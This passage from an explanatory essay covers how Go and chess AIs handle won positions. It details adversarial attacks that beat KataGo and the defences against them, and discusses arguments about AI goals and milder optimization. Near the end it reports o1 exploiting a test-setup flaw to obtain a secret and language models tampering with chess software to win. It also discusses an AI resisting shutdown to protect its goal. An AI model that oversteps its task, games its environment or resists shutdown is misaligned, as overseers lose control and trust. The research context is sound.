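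In the same paper, search-contempt beat ordinary search by about 70 Elo in normal chess. But the ordinary search chose some of its moves at random to give its games the variety that training requires, so the match doesn't show that search-contempt is better against an equal opponent when both sides play their best moves.

### Draws against human players

In November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against players in Jerusalem. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results, along with Leela's blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50:

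| Opponents | Average rating | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, all players | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, blitz | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 |

The extra thinking time helped the human players enormously, by about 600 Elo on the blog's estimate.

The odds versions still accept draws. They are configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, Leela's expected score falls below 50%, so it often allows an early repetition even against a player it would probably beat. According to the blog, weaker players take these draws while stronger ones play on, which would explain why Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents. The Jerusalem games don't show this pattern clearly. Titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others drew 3 of 14.

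The same thing happened at longer odds in 2026, when Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds versions, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games. He reports in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that only Jeffery Xiong managed it, with a total score of 20–14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it played for closed positions that were hard to win without giving back material. Drawing was fairly easy, though, since Leela generally allowed a repetition if it was still far behind.

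A lower value for draws would make Leela play on in those positions. That would probably win more games against weak players, but against someone like Xiong it would turn some of Leela's draws into losses.

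## When the program is wrong about being ahead

Passing and slack moves are harmless when a program has really won, but they can lose the game if the program is wrong about being ahead. A program may pass because it has won and no move would improve the result, or because the final board it predicts differs from the one the rules will score. It may also leave a threat unanswered because its network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe from capture.

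*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) includes a position where passing is correct. KataGo, playing Black, is ahead, and the only points still open are in a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. Another version of KataGo, which a special rule bars from passing, moves first in the seki and loses by 25.5 points. A program therefore can't avoid trouble just by refusing to pass, because it also has to determine whether the game is won.

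### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this by training new programs, which they call adversaries, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The method resembles self-play, with a few changes:

1. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, which learns nothing from the games.
2. When the adversary's search reaches a position with KataGo to move, it takes the reply from KataGo's network instead of its own.
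3. The adversary trains only on the positions where it was its own turn.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the network's parameters. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Training the first successful adversary took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secures a corner and scatters a few weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds these stones and could easily capture them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and it wins when the score is counted.

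The count depends on how the rules treat dead stones, which are stones their owner can't save. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. These matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard in computer Go, which score the board as it stands. Stones left on the board normally count as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to neither player.

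Suppose the adversary's corner is worth 113 points. The rest of the board holds 47 KataGo stones, 20 scattered adversary stones and 181 empty points that touch both colours. Leaving out komi, the two ways of counting give:

| | KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing the scattered stones | 248 | 113 | +135 |
| Scoring the board as it stands | 47 | 133 | −86 |

The example is invented, but its margins match the averages Wang and colleagues found. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo without search passed and lost 247 times. After its last move on the board, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points. In the other 3 games it didn't pass, and it won.

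The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which Wang and colleagues estimate is as strong as a weak professional. But human amateurs beat the adversary easily. Even a program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, usually because of the komi.

A very small search largely stops KataGo from being tricked into passing when that loses the game. With 8 playouts per move, KataGo still lost 87.8% of games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly. With 16, it lost 8%, and with 32 the adversary could no longer exploit it. Two passes in a row end the game, so when a playout includes them, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. A few such playouts should be enough to show that passing loses.

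*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the paper, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo when it used enough search to be nearly superhuman. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of ordinary matches and found lower win rates.

### Whether the pass attack was a fair test

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. In xutw21's Reddit thread, ThatSpysASpy argued that the pass was correct and that beating KataGo under a scoring method it "wasn't designed for" proved little, unless it had trained under that method. KellinPelrine, whose name matches that of the Go expert on the published paper, raised the related concern that a program can accept a set of rules as a setting without having learned to play out the captures those rules require, because its training games might all have used a more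 human version of the rules.

A critic in the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* made the same complaint about technicalities, but later called the situation "less clearcut" than it had first appeared.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that its network received as an input. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more like a human. They say that this version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in training as any other set of rules. That may still not be very common, since KataGo's developer told them that it made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rules with only minor differences, such as whether players may capture their own stones.

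*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website for the attack, acknowledges that KataGo's confidence was "in a way" right, because it could simply have captured the stones. Under the conventions people use, the losing side could only have disputed the count and played on, and KataGo would then have captured them. The attack is therefore a fair test of whether KataGo can follow the rules it is given, but poor evidence that it misjudges Go as people play it.

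The reason the network got the count wrong is harder to identify. The predicted margin is close to what a human count would give, which suggests that the network gave too little weight to the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the adversary's games were too unlike KataGo's training games for its predictions to be reliable. Both could be true, since strong players rarely leave so much of the board unsettled when they pass. The task isn't too hard for a neural network, since at the end of the same games the adversary's own network predicted the score with a typical error of about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by about 223.

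### Capturing a loop of stones

The dispute over scoring doesn't affect the second attack. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. This adversary wins by capturing a large group:

1. It builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds that group, and its own stones join up into a loop.
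3. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the loop, and the adversary captures it.

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo searched 1,600 playouts per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones with one simple move at any time until move 189, and the Go expert who reviewed the game thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found that move.

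KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and collapses only at the end, often one move before the capture. More search reduces the danger but doesn't remove it:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 playouts per move. A move with ten million playouts takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

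The researchers also retested KataGo on the last winnable position from each of ten games it had lost. With the original 1,600 playouts, it had chosen a losing move every time, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten. These games were against an earlier adversary. The final adversary had trained against larger searches and set traps that took longer to close, about 8.4 moves on average instead of 6.4. In five positions from games against this final adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion playouts.

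People can use the same trick without a computer's help. The team's Go expert learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

Wu has suggested that information about liberties, the empty points next to a block of stones, passes from stone to stone within the network. In a loop, the information would come round again and the network would count the same liberties more than once. A loop with 6 liberties might then look as safe as a block with 12. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, even though the winner and the best move stayed the same. This shows that the loop matters, but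 it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

### Whether valuing the margin would help

KataGo had a score utility throughout its training, so these games test whether rewarding points stops passive play. The reward didn't prevent either mistake.

In the pass attack, KataGo's network predicted a huge win, so capturing the scattered stones would have seemed to add nothing. The objective was not at fault. With c at 0.5 and x₀ at 134.5, KataGo's utility is 1.00 for the result it predicted and −1.47 for a loss by 86 points. With an accurate score estimate, any program would have captured the stones, whether its objective counted points or only wins. KataGo also played these games mostly without search, so the score utility could influence its moves only through what the network had learned.

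The loop attack also works against large searches, where the score utility can directly affect the choice of move. Wang and colleagues don't list the score utility's weight in their matches or try the attack with that weight at zero. But programs that count only wins have the same flaw. With no further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of 132 games and ELF OpenGo, a similar program from Facebook, in 3.5% of 142. The Go expert also beat Leela Zero with the program searching 100,000 playouts per move. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and was predicting KataGo's replies, so its low win rates against these two programs don't show that they are safer.

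Valuing points could make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a defensive move would save the loop but lose 2 points elsewhere. With the score weight at 0.5, KataGo values those 2 points as much as 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points of win probability, depending on how uncertain the final margin is. If KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99%, the defensive move can add at most 1 percentage point, so KataGo rejects it. A program that values only winning would play the move if its search detected any benefit.

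An early, weak version of KataGo shows how unnecessary defence can help. As the adversary's training progressed, its win rate against this version fell. Wang and colleagues think the weak version was no better at detecting the trap, but made many defensive moves when far ahead, including some that lost points, and a few of these happened to save its stones. They compare it to a beginner who defends everywhere because he can't tell where he needs to. The weak version came from the same training run as the strong ones, so its caution probably came from poor judgment rather than a different objective.

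### Rules for when to pass

To stop the pass attack, Wang and colleagues used an exact test of whether stones are safe, which David Benson published in 1976. It finds the blocks that the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed on every turn. Go programmers call such blocks pass-alive. For one player's stones, the test works like this:

1. List the player's blocks and the regions that they enclose.
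2. Count a region as vital to a block if every empty point in the region is next to that block.
3. Discard every block with fewer than two vital regions.
4. Discard every region that borders a discarded block.
5. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. The blocks that remain are pass-alive.

The opponent cannot capture a block with two vital regions, because that would require filling one region completely while the block still had a liberty in the other, which the rules of capture make impossible.

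The test doesn't use a network, so an unusual position can't make it give a wrong answer. But it is very strict. A block around two single empty points passes, but a wall around 50 empty points usually fails because most of those points don't touch the wall, even if every good player would call the area safe.

The rules in these matches already removed enemy stones from territory that passed the test. In the pass attack, KataGo's large area was too open to qualify, so the adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board.

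The defence barred KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory, and from passing while it had a move anywhere else. KataGo then won all 1,600 games against the pass adversary, which confirms that it had been losing because it passed. But the rule makes KataGo drag out games that are clearly over, and it caused the loss in the seki. The defended program was probably slightly weaker in normal play, winning 456 of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 playouts, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as about equally strong.

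KataGo's milder passing rules include a small bias towards passing when further play would not change the score, which is sensible only if KataGo predicts the score correctly. In the pass attack, such a bias would have favoured passing, which was the losing move.

Version 1.8.1 of KataGo added "friendly passing" for play against people. If the opponent has just passed and no move would gain anything, KataGo is more likely to pass too, without first capturing dead stones. KataGo turns the option off if the user selects the Tromp-Taylor rules by name, since those captures may then decide the game.

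KataGo's developers later changed the search itself. *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the release notes for version 1.12.4, describes a problem in positions that the network badly misjudges. If the search tries a pass and the opponent passes in reply, the search may correct the network's mistake late or not at all. The developers added what they call "a crude hack" to reduce the problem, and made the search better at distinguishing rules that require players to capture dead stones from rules that don't. Neither change helps against the loop attack, because KataGo loses its stones there without passing.

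### Training against the attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a loop attack was under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using 1,600 playouts per move beat the original adversary in all 400 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47% of games at 4,096 playouts and 7 out of 40 at 100,000, again by capturing loops. The extra training took about half as much computing as the original attack and reached a lower win rate, so Wu's change had made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary's win rate against the old KataGo also fell, from 97.3% to 55.8%.

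Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own training, which by then included more attack positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this was why it failed on large loops.

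They trained fresh adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 playouts |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing loops, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a program trained to handle one kind of loop often failed against another. The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents with the same weaknesses.

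The defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After each round of training, KataGo beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 playouts. New attacks that worked against large searches were also harder to find. One adversary won 81% of games against the final defended program at 512 playouts, but only 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 playouts. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could recapture one immediately. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to revive a dead group. Giving up the stones looks like an ordinary slack move, and KataGo does it despite being trained to value points. Like the pass attack, this attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

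### Fortresses in chess

A chess engine can be just as wrong about a fortress, but the mistake usually leads to a draw instead of a loss. Suppose the pawns are locked in a wall across the whole board, White has an extra rook, and no sacrifice breaks through. White's rooks can move behind the wall but can never reach Black's pieces. The game is a draw, but an engine that weighs material heavily may report a winning advantage.

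The engine then moves its rooks back and forth, much as Leela does in a won endgame, because every rook move leaves it a rook ahead. A search would have to reach the 50-move limit, up to 100 plies ahead, to find that the game is a draw. A bonus for faster wins doesn't help, because there is no win to speed up. An engine that gives up material to make progress may turn the draw into a loss.

Moving the rooks about does no harm, since White can't do better than a draw. The engine makes its mistake earlier, when it chooses to enter the fortress. Suppose it can either keep the position open, with a real expected score of 90%, or win a rook and let Black lock the pawns. If it rates the locked position at 95%, it takes the rook and its real expected score falls to 50%.

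Tablebases show whether a position is really won when few pieces are left, but a locked position usually has too many. Engines can also reduce their evaluation as the count towards the 50-move limit rises. If an engine multiplies its advantage by (100 − n)/100 after n plies without a capture or pawn move, an advantage of 5 pawns shrinks to 3 after 40 plies. This makes the estimate more accurate, but only once the position is already a fortress. It also penalizes slow manoeuvres in positions that really are winning, and may push the engine into a bad pawn move or capture to restart the count.

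## What the behaviour has been taken to show about AI goals

AlphaGo's narrow wins soon became an example in arguments about the goals of far more capable AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) after AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He argued that AlphaGo had given up a visible lead, which people see as part of winning, because its objective didn't include one.

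### A lead that people expected to see

Professionals who analyzed the first two games thought play had seemed to favour Lee at first and had turned towards AlphaGo only later. Yudkowsky suspected they had misread the board, and that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along through small mistakes that left the position looking even.

Human players usually try to win by building up territory, so people expected a strong opponent to be visibly ahead. AlphaGo's objective counted only the win, and the moves that made a win most likely apparently didn't produce a visible lead. Yudkowsky calls this an "unforeseen maximum", a case where the best solution under a program's objective is not the one people expected. He also calls it "edge instantiation", the tendency of extreme optimization to produce unusual solutions that lack features people think of as typical. The wider worry is that a designer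 may leave something important out of an objective because every solution the designer imagined already had it.

Yudkowsky also compared AlphaGo, which did not need to be ahead on points early, to an AI built to make paperclips, which might make none until it had finished its research and gained control of the matter around it. He drew another comparison with people facing a more capable opponent, who may not know they have lost until the end. He added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, since it had no model of human players and played as if against another copy of itself.

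An eyewitness account in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* fits this picture. About three hours into a game, Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives, whose smiles suggested they were sure of winning. The live commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, and Lee resigned about half an hour later. The program evidently evaluated the position better than the commentators did, but the account doesn't show that the program's objective made the position hard to judge.

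AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game led Yudkowsky to qualify the essay. He called it "at least partially invalidated" in a note at the top, and wrote at the end that near-even games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of superior play. He expected the question to be settled within a few years, once there were several clearly superhuman Go programs to compare.

### What later Go programs showed

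Later programs support the claim that a program gives up points when its objective doesn't include the winning margin. SAI won by much less when its search counted only wins, even with the same networks. Both versions used Monte Carlo search, so the search method can't be the whole explanation. But Yudkowsky was partly right to suspect it, because a search that counts only wins gets a weak signal in lopsided games.

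The evidence is weaker for the idea that AlphaGo didn't need a lead. Until a game is decided, every extra point makes a win more likely, so a program that maximizes only its chance of winning still plays to get ahead, as Master did. It then gives up whatever part of the lead it no longer needs. If Lee's games looked even in the middle, the more likely reason is that people misjudged them, which could also have happened with a program that maximized points.

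Slack moves are also a poor example of edge instantiation, in which an optimizer ends up at an edge because the edge scores higher. When a program chooses among moves that all win, its objective favours none of them. Trading points for safety is a better example. If a designer cared about the margin but left it out of the objective, a program with a large lead could give up nearly half of that lead for a tiny gain in win probability.

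Yudkowsky also argued that people can't expect to spot AlphaGo's mistakes, any more than they can expect to see an exploitable pattern in share prices. In his view, if a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional misjudged one of the moves. After the fourth game he conceded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". The loop attack on KataGo later showed how large such bugs can be. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes research on a category of games, some of them very simple, in which AlphaGo's training method fails.

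Yudkowsky made an exception for chess, where he thought machines had passed this flawed stage years earlier. He was mostly right about results, although engines can still misjudge fortresses.

### Stockfish and its opponent's pawns

In September 2024, Yudkowsky used chess to argue that capable programs fight for everything they can get. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes the claim that AI systems far more capable than people would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

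The argument assumes that at least one such AI would try to use all the sunlight instead of stopping when it had enough. One of Yudkowsky's two examples of systems that "go hard" in this way is OpenAI's o1 model. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret answer.

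Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because it is so good at steering games towards a win. He says that a version that let its opponent take a pawn or two could not be both as simple and as reliable at winning. He grants that someone could build a version that gives up pawns once it is certain to win, but says that it would not be simpler.

In the discussion below the essay, Maxwell Peterson replied that AlphaGo behaves this way. He called AlphaGo "the more chill variant" of Go program and pointed to games in which it led by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and won by 0.5. Another commenter cited HexHex, a program for Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board and the margin doesn't count. HexHex takes roundabout routes when it already has a winning position. When its developers penalized long wins, the penalty either had no effect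 or made the program weaker. Lovering, Forde and colleagues likewise found in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* that AlphaZero-style programs often waste moves in Hex.

That commenter also cited KataGo's losses to the pass attack, which are a weaker example because KataGo had misjudged the score.

AlphaGo and Hex are good counterexamples to the claim about simplicity. In Go, a program trained only to win is simpler to build than one like KataGo, which needs extra parts to value points. Stockfish keeps its pawns because an extra pawn can decide a chess game that is still open, so giving one away lowers the chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to points in Go.

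NunoSempere objected that taking pawns from Stockfish is easy, and posted games in which a player captured five and six of them. Zack_M_Davis replied that the second game ended with only three pawns for the player and two for Stockfish, so Stockfish had mostly exchanged pawns. TsviBT described how to build a version that does give pawns away, by letting the opponent take a pawn whenever the evaluation is above +20 and would stay above +15 without it. He thought this would work, but only because Stockfish can't improve itself and remove the rule.

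### What indifference leaves unprotected

Peterson's reply shows that a program can be excellent at winning without trying to take everything. But that doesn't make the opponent's points safe. Suppose a Go program that counts only wins can capture a group worth 10 points, and consider three sets of invented win probabilities:

| Effect of the capture | If it captures | If it leaves the group | Choice |
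|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a possible threat | 99.3% | 99.0% | Capture |
| Makes no difference | 99.0% | 99.0% | Either |
| Creates a weakness | 98.8% | 99.0% | Leave |

The program captures the group whenever that raises its win probability at all, even though its objective gives no value to the 10 points. Protecting the group would require an objective that penalizes capturing it. A penalty equivalent to 0.5 percentage points of win probability would protect the group in all three rows, but the program would still capture it if doing so raised its win probability by a full percentage point.

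A similar question about small preferences came up in the discussion of the sunlight essay. Zack_M_Davis complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that an AI might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them because doing so would take so few of its resources. Wei Dai had answered Christiano that an AI with a one-in-a-trillion preference for protecting weaker beings might have equally small preferences for hurting them. AlphaGo doesn't support either view, because its objective gives no weight to its opponent's welfare.

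### A bounded goal and unlimited effort

AlphaGo's objective has a maximum value, since no result is worth more than a win. Such a maximum doesn't limit how much a program will do to make success more certain.

A hypothetical machine's only goal is to make 100 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted or that some are faulty, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the tenth by about 0.001. If there is no penalty for checking, checking again always serves the machine's goal. If each check carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points, the machine stops after six, because the seventh would add only 0.008.

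The machine does no harm by counting its 100 paperclips, but people who might switch it off are also a risk to the paperclips. So even a small, bounded goal can bring it into conflict with those people.

Slack moves don't show that a program is limiting its effort, since AlphaGo could run thousands of playouts to choose one. The programmers decide how long a Go program searches, and its objective normally includes no penalty for search time.

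The persistence of language models may also come more from their training than from the nature of general intelligence. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that training doesn't consistently teach these models when to give up, so they persist with every task by default. The commenter who cited HexHex expected developers to be able to fix this by rewarding a model for stopping where people would want it to, with little loss of ability elsewhere. Yudkowsky allows that such training might work on familiar kinds of problem, but thinks companies will keep building systems that push harder because those solve harder problems and earn more. The commenter thought businesses would rather buy a system that explains why a goal is out of reach than one that achieves it by alarming means.

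### Proposals for milder optimization

Some researchers want to build the limit into how a program chooses. The term "satisficer", from the economist Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, describes an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. A satisficing Go program might accept any move with a win probability of at least 90%.

Yudkowsky objects that satisficing isn't stable, because building a maximizer is also good enough. Suppose a satisficer can do a task itself with a 92% chance of success or build a maximizer that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Both options pass a 90% threshold, so the rule allows either, but this doesn't mean the satisficer would build the maximizer. A tie-break in favour of the least drastic option would prevent that, but then the safety would come from the tie-break rather than from satisficing, and someone would have to define "drastic".

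Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a different rule, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI that maximizes its stock-market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would choose its plan like this:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the plans that human traders would try and how often they would try each one.
2. Rank the plans by expected profit.
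3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Pick a plan at random from that fraction, in the original proportions.

A quantilizer can make no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and 3 of them, including the most profitable, would crash the market. A maximizer always picks the most profitable plan, so it crashes the market every time. A trader who picks at random causes a crash 0.3% of the time, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes one at most 3% of the time.

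This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the program becomes more selective. With q at 0.01, the chance of a crash could reach 30%. The guarantee can also weaken over long tasks. If a program applies the rule separately to each of three steps with q at 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but then the base distribution has to cover whole plans.

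Forethought, a research organization, also says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. It favours AI systems that are risk-averse in the sense that they value each additional gain less, much as KataGo's score utility levels off at large margins. A reader objected that such a system would rebel only when it was almost sure to succeed, so people would get no early warning. Forethought replied that a system might instead accept payment for revealing evidence of its misaligned goals, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. Utility that levels off discourages a system from gambling for more, but doesn't stop it from taking more when that is safe.

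*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and argues for programs that don't maximize any objective function. Quantilizers still rank plans by a utility function, which may leave out something important. Designers could instead give a program a target. To win 90% of its games, for example, it could use a plan that wins 95% of the time in two-thirds of them and a plan that wins 80% of the time in the rest. It would then have no incentive to raise its success rate towards 100%, though a target alone doesn't make either plan safe.

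### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A 40-point win in Go gives a player no advantage in the next game, whereas money, energy and computing power stay useful after a task is finished. A match decided by total points over 100 games would be closer to tasks where resources carry over. A program that maximized only its chance of winning that match would try to gain every point it could, even in games it was already sure to win, until the match was safe. AlphaGo's slack moves therefore depend on how Go is scored as well as on an objective that counts only wins.

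Late in a game of Go, a program can also be too far ahead to lose. An AI acting in the world could rarely prove that nothing would undo its success, so it would usually have some reason to gather more resources or remove a possible threat.

An AI that wins without taking every available point still makes its opponent lose. In the argument over Stockfish's pawns, gwern stressed that defeat ends whatever else the opponent was trying to do in the game. NunoSempere replied that people can rewind a game against Stockfish, and that he mostly uses it to analyze his own games, so its strength serves his purposes. Both points are true of chess, but people can rewind the game only because Stockfish's moves have no effect beyond the board.

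AlphaGo could only place a stone, pass or resign, but a system with access to a computer can also act outside the game, even when its task is a board game. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed frontier models* studies language models in a chess game that they can't win fairly. The models sometimes tamper with the game's software to win.
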